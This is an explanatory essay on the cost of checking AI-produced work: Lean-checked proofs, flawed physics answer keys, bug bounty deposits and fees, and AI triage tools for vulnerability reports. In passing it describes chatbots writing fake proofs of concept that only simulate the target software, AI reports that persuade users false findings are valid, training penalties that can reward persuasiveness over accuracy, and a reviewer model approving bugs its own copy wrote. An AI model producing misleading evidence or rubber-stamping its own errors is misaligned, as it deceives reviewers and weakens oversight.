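Experts can also come to understand a proof after Lean has checked it. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much less data a quantum computer can read than an ordinary one when answering yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it. Lean had already shown that the steps were valid, and the experts' reading makes it much less likely that the formal statement is wrong and lets them use the ideas elsewhere.

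Even if everyone agrees on a theorem, its practical importance may be unclear. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published machine-checked proofs about lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One showed that a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than experts had believed possible. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged that this attack does not break the US lattice-based standards, but expected it to improve. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to those standards.

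Like other results in complexity theory, the theorem concerns only how the work grows with key size. But a bank choosing an encryption standard needs to know whether anyone could use the attack on keys of the size it uses, and how soon that might change. The panel's task resembled severity assessment in bug triage.

### When experts have to grade the answers

Without a formal proof, experts have to judge the argument as well as the statement. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions, then judged candidate answers this way. Of the 200 they could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask, and some of those 13 turned out to have known solutions.

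The experts therefore read about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended question. If a proof assistant had removed the 137 flawed answers first, they would have read about five. In this example, machine checking saves two thirds of the reading, but most of the remaining answers would still be correct solutions to the wrong problem. The model is old, and a better one would produce fewer flawed proofs but might misread the questions just as often.

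In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had not published. OpenAI claimed to have solved six (Anthropic, 2026). After comments from the organisers and other mathematicians, OpenAI concluded that one of its six solutions was wrong.

An answer that is a single number takes much less work to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer is a number that is hard to guess, so a program can compare a model's answer with the contributor's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars.

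Astra initially scored nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes how the organisers gave it the human solutions and asked it to explain its mistakes. Its explanations attributed several of the mismatches to errors in the human solutions. The experts rechecked their solutions and corrected subtle errors, after which Astra's answers matched. The change in score suggests that four or five of the 50 original solutions were wrong.

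Errors in an answer key matter more as the people or systems being graded improve. If eight answers in a key of 100 are wrong, and nobody makes the same mistakes as the key, nobody can score above 92.

| Problems the model solves correctly | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 45 | 11% |
| 98% | about 10 | 80% |

When an answer differs from the key, a grader who trusts the key is usually right to mark it wrong if it came from the weaker model, but usually mistaken if it came from the stronger one. Rechecking the stronger model's disagreements with that same key is therefore worth an expert's time, especially since there are so few of them.

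Andreas Karch, who had contributed one of the wrong solutions, now uses Astra to check one of his old papers for errors each day. He told Kagan-Kans that the model returns comments on almost every one. Some of those comments may be trivial or mistaken, and he has to read them to find out.

Open-ended research is harder to grade. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) had agents plan and carry out research based on physicists' own projects and write it up as a paper. To pass, the work had to satisfy automatic tests and the essential points in an expert-written list of criteria. None of the 26 combinations of models and settings passed more than 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. That is far below Astra's 98%, but the tasks are different, and a paper can fail in many more ways than a single number can. The most common weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, which a program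 that compares final answers would not detect directly.

### What it cost to verify seL4

Software developers can use proof assistants to show that a program satisfies its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C satisfy the specification. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. Even without those nine, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel. The team expected the proof for another, similar kernel to take about six person-years.

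The proof relied on assumptions, including that the C compiler, the hardware, and the small amounts of assembly code worked correctly. A flaw in any of these could still make the running system fail.

The specification must also describe everything that users need. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof assistant will confirm this. The missing requirement, that the output contain exactly the same items as the input, is easy to spot, but an operating system has many more requirements, and some of them conflict.

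Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries suggest that AI agents can now write proofs much more cheaply than seL4's developers could. Such agents would have saved the seL4 team most of its work. But the team also spent about four person-months on the main specification, twice as long as it spent turning a working prototype into C. An AI model could draft such a specification today, but the people who rely on the kernel would still need someone to read it and decide whether it specifies what they need.

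## Can those who submit work be made to bear the cost of checking it?

An author who wants Lean to accept a proof has to supply every step, and so does much of the checking. Bug reporters rarely have to meet such a strict standard. As reports multiplied, vendors and platforms looked for ways to make reporters do more of the checking, or at least pay for it. They have charged for submissions, limited who can submit reports and how many they can send, demanded evidence, and stopped paying bounties.

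### Why long shots pay

A reporter gains on average from sending a report whenever the bounty times the chance of payment exceeds the reporter's own cost, no matter how long the recipient spends checking it. Suppose the bounty is 1,000 dollars, and a report written with AI costs one dollar and has a 2% chance of being right. The expected payment is 20 dollars, so the reporter gains 19 dollars on average. Fifty such reports cost the reporter 50 dollars and contain about one real flaw. If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, at 100 dollars an hour, checking all fifty costs the vendor 5,000 dollars.

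The work of writing a report used to discourage people from submitting ones that were unlikely to earn a bounty. Someone who spends eight hours on a report and values each hour at 50 dollars needs a 40% chance of earning a 1,000 dollar bounty to break even. If a report costs one dollar to produce, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that answering follow-up questions also used to take real effort, which discouraged people from submitting reports they barely believed.

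A deposit that the reporter loses on rejection restores some of that cost. With a chance *p* of being right, a bounty *B*, a cost *c* and a deposit *D*, the average gain is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *c*.

A report with a 2% chance of being valid breaks even on average at a deposit of 19.39 dollars. A deposit of 20 dollars therefore makes it unprofitable, while a reporter who is right half the time still gains an average of nearly 500 dollars per report.

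| Charge per report | Average gain at a 2% chance | Average gain at a 50% chance | Lowest chance worth submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19 | $499 | 0.1% |
| $20 deposit | −$0.60 | $489 | 2.1% |
| $100 deposit | −$79 | $449 | 9.2% |
| $100 fee, never refunded | −$81 | $399 | 10.1% |

These calculations assume that reporters know how likely they are to be right. If an AI model convinces someone that a false finding is 90% likely to be valid, they expect to gain almost 900 dollars and will readily put down a 20-dollar deposit. The deposit will deter them only after they have lost it a few times. A commenter on a post by Stenberg saw this as an advantage, because losing money would teach people not to trust AI reports they hadn't properly validated.

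The effect of a deposit also depends heavily on what counts as a rejection. Of Anthropic's 45 November findings in curl, 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities. If curl had required a deposit of 100 dollars per report, lost whenever the maintainers did not confirm a vulnerability, Anthropic would have lost 3,600 dollars for reporting those 36 bugs.

### Deposits and fees on crypto platforms

Companies that run bounties for cryptocurrency software have gone furthest in charging reporters, perhaps because those reporters already have digital wallets. Some bounties on Cantina, one such platform, require a deposit. In Cantina's example, a reporter who deposits $100 gets it back if the finding is valid or out of scope. Cantina keeps the deposit only if the finding is low-effort or AI-generated.

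Keeping the deposit only when a report is low-effort protects people who make honest mistakes, but it weakens the deterrent. If triagers class one in five wrong reports as low-effort, the deposit has to be about 97 dollars instead of 20 to deter someone whose reports are valid 2% of the time. Triagers also have to judge how hard the reporter tried.

Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, proposed that people who submit bug reports pay a deposit of about $100. His company had spent a lot of engineering time on worthless reports. He would refund anyone who was at all earnest. If that led to too many arguments, he would charge a fee instead and let the company receiving the report decide whether to refund it. He admits that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, collect the fees and never pay a reward.

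Jump Crypto, which develops the Firedancer software for running the Solana blockchain, chose to charge a fee for vulnerability reports in October 2026. Each submission costs 1 SOL, or about 100 dollars, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費* (吳, 2026). Jump Crypto destroys the money, so it can't profit from rejecting reports. Nobody gets a refund, even for a valid finding. Reports may not exceed 3,000 characters, which addresses Stenberg's complaint about long reports.

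The fee was a response to a contest in April and May, when 162 researchers sent 809 reports containing 127 distinct security problems. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, so there were at most about 250 valid reports and at least 550 invalid ones. At the worst point, 299 reports were waiting, and engineers fixed important bugs late because they were busy with invalid submissions.

A fee of this kind is also paid by people who find a real flaw but couldn't have known that someone else had just reported it. And a flat fee deters guesses about minor flaws far more than guesses about serious ones. Jump Crypto offers up to 300,000 dollars for a critical flaw in Solana's new voting system, so a report with a one-in-2,500 chance of earning the full amount is still worth 120 dollars on average, which is more than the fee. To discourage such guesses, the fee would have to rise with the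 severity the reporter claims.

The fee is too new to have a track record, and its effect will be hard to isolate because Jump Crypto raised rewards at the same time. It doubled its standard rewards until 20 November, and tripled them for the voting system.

People have repeatedly suggested to Stenberg that curl should charge too. He thinks dropping the bounty was the better solution. Collecting money from many countries is complicated, and refunds, disputed payments and complaints would give the maintainers more work. A charge would also keep out some people with real findings. He hasn't ruled out charging in the future, but without a bounty, even a reporter who is certain to be right would be paying to help.

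### Track records and rate limits

A platform can make reporters stake their reputation instead of money. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes several such rules. Since 2023, Sherlock, which runs security contests for crypto projects, has withheld payment from researchers who have too few valid reports or whose share of valid reports is too low. A reader of Cohen's post puts the thresholds at two valid reports and more than 20% of submissions valid. Code4rena limits how many reports researchers with a poor record may send, and the Node.js programme on HackerOne blocked newcomers with no record.

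Under Sherlock's rule, a researcher with ten valid reports out of 40 can submit nine more wrong ones and still get paid. A tenth brings the share of valid reports down to exactly 20% and stops the payments, so the researcher has much more to lose from a careless report than a 20-dollar deposit. Someone who is right 2% of the time never gets paid, unless early luck gives them a good record.

Someone with no record has no reputation to lose, and anyone with a bad record can start again by opening another account. Vendors can demand proof of identity or exclude newcomers, but this shuts out first-time reporters with real findings. Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings were not enough to protect curl in 2025. That is the clearest result available for this kind of rule, though it comes from one unusually popular target.

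An invitation-only programme is more selective still. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, the vendor profits most by inviting fewer researchers than the expected number of attackers, though the best number to invite rises with the number of attackers. This is because each extra researcher adds to the competition for the same flaws. A shortage of triagers can't be the reason, since the model doesn't charge the vendor for reading reports.

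Rate limits, by contrast, reduce the number of reports from each account but don't make bad ones unprofitable. Immunefi, the platform that hosted the Firedancer contest, allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a reward. A researcher with many candidate findings therefore has a reason to submit one with a 50% chance of earning 1,000 dollars before one with a 2% chance. But someone with nothing better than 2% candidates will still send one every day, and a hundred such people will send a hundred.

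Apple's limit on open reports shows how a cap can delay credible disclosures. In August, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reported concerns about such delays, and the blocked report of a flaw in macOS screen sharing later confirmed them. A vendor could let each researcher choose an open report to withdraw to make room for a more urgent one. That would help an honest researcher with one serious finding, but not one with more serious findings than the limit allows.

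Ellis objects to all such gates except as a temporary measure, because a vulnerability that someone has found is dangerous whether or not the vendor has the capacity to review the report. He thinks vendors should fix triage, which is the overloaded part, and improve submissions through education and better tools for researchers. He is right that a gate doesn't remove the danger, but his remedy depends on reporters wanting to be accurate. Someone who profits from sending guesses with a 2% chance of being right has little reason to use a tool that would filter them out.

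### A proof of concept as the entry fee

In May 2026 GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each bug reported to its bounty programme. GitHub advises newcomers to read the list of ineligible findings first, and tells people who send many reports that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. It then introduced a new reward structure for reports submitted from 27 July (GitHub, 2026).

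Requiring a proof of concept used to discourage weak reports, partly as a fee would, because writing one took skill and time. AI has removed most of that effort. If a model can produce a proof of concept for three dollars, the requirement raises the lowest chance of success at which a report is worth submitting from 0.1% to 0.4% in the example above. The requirement is still useful because the triager can run the proof of concept to check the report.

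Even that benefit has limits. Under the Firedancer contest's rules, listed on Immunefi's *Audit Comp* page, reports without reproduction steps and code snippets without demonstrated impact did not qualify, but at least two thirds of the submissions were still invalid. The rule may have kept out many more invalid reports, but the queue was still unmanageable.

One of Cohen's readers had the same experience with a contest for another crypto project, in which judges went through hundreds of reports and accepted only a few issues. People who don't review the report their chatbot writes don't review its proof of concept either. The reader had seen chatbots write Python simulations that were hard to follow and hard to refute. Such a program runs, but it tests the chatbot's imitation of the software. A vendor can avoid this by supplying an unmodified copy of its software and accepting only demonstrations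 against that copy.

Requiring proof of exploitation can also exclude true reports. Oyama and colleagues recount that GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, told organisations about private keys it had found in public. Triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation. GitGuardian could show that the keys were exposed, but to show what they opened, it would have had to break in with them, which was the attack the reports were meant to prevent.

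### Paying for validation, or not paying at all

Suppose a reporter has ten possible bugs, only one of them real, and checking each would take 50 dollars' worth of effort. The reporter earns 1,000 dollars whether or not they check first, and checking all ten would cost them 500. They therefore submit all ten unchecked, and the vendor pays 100 dollars to check each one.

A bonus can change this. If the vendor pays an extra 600 dollars for reports from people who validate their findings, the reporter comes out 100 dollars ahead by checking. The vendor reviews one report instead of ten, which saves 900 dollars and leaves 300 after the bonus. Both gain because the reporter can check for less than the vendor can. Such a bonus gains them nothing when the vendor can check for less, as when the question is what the software was meant to do.

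The bonus has to depend on something that unchecked submissions would lower, such as the share of the reporter's submissions that are valid. If the vendor paid it on every valid report, a reporter could send all ten unchecked and still collect it for the one real finding. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled this problem in a 2016 paper on misaligned incentives for validating bug bounty reports. According to Oyama and colleagues, theirs is the closest existing model to one that puts a price on handling reports. Their result is theoretical, not a measurement of a working programme.

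In *Google stopped paying for tails*, a post on the blog of the security company Xint, Martin (2026) argues that reports have become a commodity and that validation and repair are what matter now. If so, paying the same for validated and unvalidated findings makes little sense. Xint sells security tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Ending payment removes the financial incentive to submit reports. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that Google stopped paying for product flaws in its open-source software because its staff could not keep up. After curl ended its bounty, the number of reports fell sharply, then rose far above its old level as AI models improved. Since people still sent reports without pay, reputation evidently matters too, especially to companies that sell AI security tools and want to show what they can find.

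An older study by Sridhar and Ng, cited by Oyama and colleagues, supports this. It covered more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne and found that larger bounties attracted few additional reports. That suggests a vendor might lose few reports by ending payment, but the average may hide the loss of the people it most wants to keep. Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that even reducing the reward would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled professionals.

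### When does keeping researchers out help the vendor?

Oyama and colleagues built a model, posted in November 2026, to calculate when rules like these are worthwhile for a vendor. It extends a model by Gal-Or and colleagues in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Whoever searches harder is more likely to find a flaw first. A researcher who wins earns a bounty and some reputation, while an attacker who wins does damage.

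The new model adds two costs. Researchers bear a participation cost, called friction, which represents whatever the platform demands of them, such as a deposit or a proof of concept. They join until one more researcher would not find it worthwhile, so more friction means fewer researchers. Attackers don't bear this cost because they don't use the platform. The vendor bears a triage cost equal to *b* times the researchers' total search effort, where *b* combines the number of reports per unit of effort with the cost of processing each report.

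In the main example, an increase in friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. Each of the nine searches somewhat harder, but total effort still falls by 60%. In the model's own units, which don't correspond to dollars, the vendor's total cost works out as

13.10 + 9.25*b* before the increase and 14.28 + 3.68*b* after it.

If triage is free (*b* = 0), the friction costs the vendor 1.18 because attackers win more races. If triage is expensive, the vendor saves more on reports than it loses to attackers. The two effects balance when *b* is about 0.21. The more a vendor stands to lose from an attack, the higher *b* must be before friction benefits the vendor. When Oyama and colleagues raised the damage per exploited flaw from 30 to 100, the balance point rose from 0.21 to 0.85.

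This part of the analysis assumes that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its bounty gains nothing from friction, because it can discourage researchers more cheaply by lowering the bounty.

A platform may not notice the harm, because it sees higher success rates even though the software is less well protected. With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

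The model contains no low-quality reports, which Oyama and colleagues admit is its deeper omission. Platforms introduced these rules to deter spam, so the model counts the side effect of friction, the loss of capable researchers, but leaves out most of its intended benefit. Including spam would strengthen the case for friction. At a *b* of 0.1, the rule in the main example leaves the vendor about 0.62 worse off, so it would benefit the vendor overall if it also prevented more than 0.62 in losses from spam.

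Other assumptions probably make friction look worse than it is. The example assumes that attackers win most races, but only a few per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. With less successful attackers, the balance point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. Attackers may also be looking for different flaws. RAND, a research institute, found that someone else discovered less than 1% of the flaws in its data within 90 days, but about 40% over 14 years. The vendor loses less when a researcher leaves if no attacker was about to find the flaws that researcher would have found.

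A vendor can apply one test without knowing *b*. It multiplies the number of severe reports it no longer receives by the damage from one exploited flaw, then compares the result with what it saves on triage and bounties. Suppose it saves $300,000 and receives two fewer severe reports, and an exploited flaw would cost $100,000. Even if attackers found both flaws, the vendor would lose only $200,000, so the rule helped. If an exploited flaw would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might find neither.

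### Minor flaws in public

curl has tried to spread the cost of checking instead of charging reporters for it. Its public handling of minor flaws, which began on 26 October 2026, is part of what Stenberg calls a survival strategy. He had also noticed that whenever curl announced new flaws and their fixes, many researchers fed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair. If those people can see the work earlier, they may find an incomplete fix before curl releases it.

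Reporters do a little more of the work under this policy. If someone reports a minor flaw privately on HackerOne, the maintainers close the report, publish it and ask the sender to submit it again in public. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, because a careful reporter can now check whether curl's maintainers already know of a flaw. Nearly half the valid reports in the Firedancer contest were duplicates, so making reports public would have saved a lot of reading there.

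The risk is that attackers can read the tracker too. curl used to fix minor flaws quietly, but it now labels them publicly as security flaws. Each flaw's CVE identifier is also visible as soon as curl assigns it, although the entry reaches the official database only with the release that contains the fix. With an eight-week release cycle, a flaw reported just after a release could be public for almost two months before most users can install a corrected version. Stenberg calls this exposure unfortunate but unavoidable, and limits it to flaws that are "not terrible". He worries less about somebody posting a serious flaw publicly by mistake.

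Stenberg observed in early November that the titles of the first reports tended not to mention security, so a maintainer has to notice the security implication in the text and apply the right label. He hopes others will speak up if the team misses such a report.

Anthropic's 45 findings were a much larger test. The maintainers, working in the open, reached a verdict on them within two weeks, which suggests that the process can handle a large batch. The policy was meant to change how much of the work outsiders do, but it is unclear how much they did here. Volunteers may prefer to look for new flaws, which earns them credit, rather than check somebody else's.

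### Charging an AI system

An AI system has no money of its own to lose, but a vendor can demand a deposit from the company that runs it, just as it would from a person. Inside a company that uses AI for its own technical work, the closest equivalent is a penalty during training. If an accepted finding scores one point, a rejected one loses *d* points and submitting nothing scores zero, then submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of acceptance exceeds *d*/(1 + *d*). A penalty of one point makes this threshold 50%, and a penalty of four points makes it 80%.

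A higher bar saves reviewers time but also teaches the system to withhold findings it is unsure of. An overseer would usually want to hear about a catastrophic flaw that is 30% likely to be real, so the penalty, like a deposit, should depend on what is at stake. Because the penalty also depends on the reviewer's verdict, it can still reward persuasiveness over accuracy.

Submission limits and track records carry over to AI systems more easily. An overseer can accept only ten findings a day and make the system choose them, without worrying that it will open a second account. Copies of the same model share strengths and weaknesses, so one copy's record is evidence about the others, at least on similar tasks. A new model would have to build its own record.

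Requiring evidence is the most promising of these methods, because an AI system needs only computing time to meet a requirement that would drive away a human volunteer. An overseer can refuse to read any submission that lacks a proof of concept that works on a clean copy of the software, a test that fails before a repair and passes after it, or a formal proof. The overseer still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim that matters, and some true claims, such as that a design is unwise, cannot be backed by evidence that a machine can check.

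## Can AI systems do the checking?

A vendor that demands evidence still has to examine it, and several companies now leave much of that work to AI. An automated checker can often confirm a reported failure for a few dollars. Its dismissals are harder to trust, because a real flaw it rejects may never reach a person.

### From report to verdict

An automated checker tests each report in stages and can reject it at any of them. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three AI agents. The first reads the report and the source code, looking for a factual mistake in the report. One report claimed that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made a call whose result the Rust programming language leaves undefined. The agent located the call, compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report without running anything.

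If the first agent finds no mistake, a second writes a proof of concept and runs it. A third decides what signal would reveal the flaw, then runs the same proof of concept in a fresh environment. It isn't given the second agent's reasoning, and it is instructed to rely on its own run over any logs it receives. It also rejects demonstrations that depend on an unrealistic setup. Whatever passes all three agents goes to a person. In tests, the first agent made 72% of the correct rejections, the second 21% and the third 7%.

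Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a scanner, codenamed MDASH, that looks for flaws in the company's own code and then checks its findings. Some agents propose flaws, and others argue for and against each one. The system merges findings that describe the same flaw, then tries to build an input that triggers each remaining flaw. In a bounty queue, a checker would also have to compare each report with earlier ones and rate its severity.

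The separate stages matter because ordinary coding agents check bug reports poorly. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 96 real and 96 false bug reports and asked them to either produce a valid proof of concept or state that none was possible. On their own, the agents nearly always produced a supposed proof of concept, even when there was no bug.

| Checker | False reports rejected (of 96) | Real reports validly demonstrated (of 96) | Cost per report |
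|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 4 | 43 | $2.42 |
| The same model with AnyPoC | 82 | 62 | $5.02 |
| Codex alone | 14 | 47 | $1.26 |
| The same model with AnyPoC | 92 | 61 | $2.61 |

The test favoured AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports during an earlier search. On the reports from other people, it still rejected 40 or 47 of the 48 false ones, depending on the model, but it validly demonstrated only 24 or 26 of the 48 real ones. A vendor that dismissed every report AnyPoC couldn't demonstrate would miss about half of the real bugs.

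### Planted flaws and past cases

Microsoft tested the MDASH scanner on StorageDrive, a device driver with 21 planted flaws that the company uses in job interviews. Microsoft has never published the driver, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In one run, MDASH found all 21 flaws and reported no false positives. Microsoft also ran it on old versions of two Windows components. It found 96% of the 28 flaws confirmed over five years in one component and all seven in the other.

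Seven cases are too few to establish a detection rate near 100%. A scanner that finds only two thirds of such flaws would still find all seven about 6% of the time. Microsoft says these tests cover past flaws and don't predict how many future flaws the scanner will find.

These tests also measure a different skill from triage. All the past cases were confirmed flaws, so they can't show how often the system would accept a false claim. The planted flaws do test for false alarms, but only in one small program with many real flaws. In a live queue, nobody knows the right answers beforehand, many claims are wrong or trivial, and the people submitting claims want the checker to accept them.

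Microsoft's later analysis, *Beyond the benchmark*, examines the 52 of 1,507 CyberGym tasks in which an improved version of the system triggered no crash. In eight, the scanning agents missed the flaw. In ten, they found it, but the validating agents rejected it as false. In the other 34, the system could not build a working proof of concept, often because the program accepted only elaborate inputs such as fonts or video files.

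One of the ten wrong rejections involved a use-after-free flaw. The scanning agent had warned vaguely of a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" some memory. The validator couldn't find a way for that to happen and dismissed the finding. A newer model, GPT-5.5, identified the line that frees the memory, which gave the validator a specific path to check. Automated checkers, like human ones, can reject a true claim because it is badly described.

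### What a filter does to a queue

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, of which 50 are real, and a filter passes 95% of the real ones and 10% of the others. People then receive about 142 reports, 47 or 48 real and 95 false, so only a third are real. The filter also rejects two or three reports of real flaws.

This still saves reviewers a lot of time. If a real report takes eight hours to review and a false one takes an hour, total review time falls from 1,350 hours to 475, and review time per confirmed finding falls from 27 hours to 10. Reviewers spend 855 fewer hours on false reports, or about 340 fewer for every real flaw they miss.

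The same filter is much less useful when more of the reports are valid. If 500 of the 1,000 reports are real, it saves only 450 hours on false reports and dismisses 25 real flaws. That is 18 hours saved per flaw lost, or 1,800 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. A filter that made sense for curl in 2025, when fewer than one report in twenty was valid, could therefore stop being worth using as reports improve, even if its error rates stayed the same.

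Real filters can fall far short of these assumed rates. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort public HackerOne reports, it passed 91% of the valid ones but also 72% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%. Accepting every report would have been 86% accurate, because 86% of the reports in the collection were valid. In a queue where 15% of reports are valid, GPT-5 would pass 75 of every 100 reports at the same error rates, and only 18% of those would be valid.

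The model did much better when it could see how reviewers had judged similar reports. For reports of information disclosure, the researchers supplied up to three close matches with their outcomes and the reason for any rejection. GPT-5 then passed 89% of valid reports and 14% of invalid ones. In the same queue, 26 of every 100 reports would pass, and about half of those would be valid. The researchers tried this on only one type of flaw. Some of the improvement came from near-duplicates. In one case, the closest match was the report that the new one cited.

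### Removing noise and losing flaws

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify false alarms from static analysers. They spent about 20 hours labelling 50 alarms from real Java projects, then had several combinations of models and agent software judge which were false. Three of the combinations used the same agent software, OpenHands.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
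|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 12 of 18 |

GPT-5 removed the most noise, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. On HackerOne reports, it had made the opposite error and accepted nearly everything. The prompts and data differed, but the contrast shows that a vendor can't assume a model's error rates on one kind of report will hold for another.

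A better combination of model and agent software can remove more false alarms and dismiss fewer real flaws. In a second sample of 50 alarms, from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 with different agent software removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 real flaws. When the model could not explore the code, it caught only 36% of the false alarms. All these models are now old, and current ones should make fewer mistakes, but there is still a tradeoff between removing false alarms and keeping real flaws.

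### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI chose to let its AI code reviewer miss some bugs to avoid false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer, which comments on proposed code changes. It followed CriticGPT, a 2024 model that OpenAI had designed for simpler tasks and did not consider suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, which raised both its precision (the share of its comments that are right) and its recall (the share of real problems it finds).

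OpenAI wants the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose verifying a comment costs 20 dollars of a developer's time and a false alarm does a further 30 dollars of damage, perhaps by making the developer less willing to read the next comment. A comment about a bug that would cost 1,000 dollars is then worth making if it has a 5% chance of being right, while a comment about a bug that would cost 50 dollars needs at least a 63% chance.

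Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, so extra recall is useless if it drives them away. During training they favor recall, because an oversensitive check there doesn't take up a developer's attention. A human reviewer may still catch a bug that the code reviewer misses, but if a bounty filter closes a report, a human may never read it.

Developers act on many of the reviewer's comments. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These figures are signs that the comments are useful, but they don't prove that the comments are correct, since a developer may find it easier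 to accept a doubtful suggestion than to refute it.

OpenAI also found that an AI reviewer could catch a large share of the known severe problems in a code change using a small fraction of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) spent on writing it. The test set contained only problems that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. The result therefore shows that a model can find the kinds of mistakes that models already detect with little computation, but not how many other mistakes remain. When the reviewer could use only a few tokens, the share it caught also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

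### Mistakes that finder and checker share

Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. If the model is wrong about how a function works, it may write a bug and then approve it for the same reason. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in Codex's code and in people's code. It considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the comparison is hard to interpret because fewer useful comments on Codex's code could mean either that the code is better or that the reviewer misses the mistakes the model tends to make.

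A second filter is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example of 1,000 reports, the first filter wrongly passes 95. A second filter with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would cut that to nine or ten. If half of the 95 passed because of a mistake that both filters make, about 52 would remain.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends using one model to find flaws and an entirely different one to validate them. MDASH also combines several models, and treats a finding as more credible if a second model tries and fails to refute it. Sprague warns in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that finders who all use the same leading models will share those models' blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which sells access to human researchers, but the warning is plausible and also applies to checkers.

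Different tools can still make the same mistake, as Xiong and Zhang found with conventional scanners. In one test program, a user's input is stored in a table under one key and a harmless fixed value under another. The program then puts only the harmless value into a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, both flag this safe program because they detect that user input entered the table but don't track which value came out. Of the 1,303 safe test programs that at least one of four scanners flagged, 710 were flagged by the same three scanners. CodeQL alone flagged only 14, and Semgrep alone flagged 11.

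Running the code is a better safeguard than asking another model, because the program's behaviour doesn't depend on any model's assessment of it. But an AI checker still chooses the signal to look for, so it can misinterpret a successful run. And no checker can recover a flaw that the finder never reported.

### Product knowledge and severity

Many of GPT-5's mistakes on HackerOne came from not knowing what the vendor cared about. One report correctly showed that a website revealed the location of its files, but the site was outside the bounty programme. Giving GPT-5 each vendor's list of covered websites and software did not solve this. On information disclosure reports, the lists lowered accuracy from 78% to 70%, whereas examples of past decisions raised it to 89%. The lists were often too general to help, but the past decisions showed how reviewers had applied the rules.

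Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes teaching an AI tool this kind of knowledge at the software company Splunk. The instructions cover the product's design, recurring false alarms, what counts as a duplicate, and when to stop and ask a person. Someone has to update them as the product changes, because outdated instructions can produce wrong verdicts.

Judging severity is harder still. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to rate 240 bug bounty reports whose severity the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. The best result from prompting was 50% correct, compared with 39% for always answering "medium". Further training raised one model to 56%. Prompted models rated at least 45% of reports too high in every test. With a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

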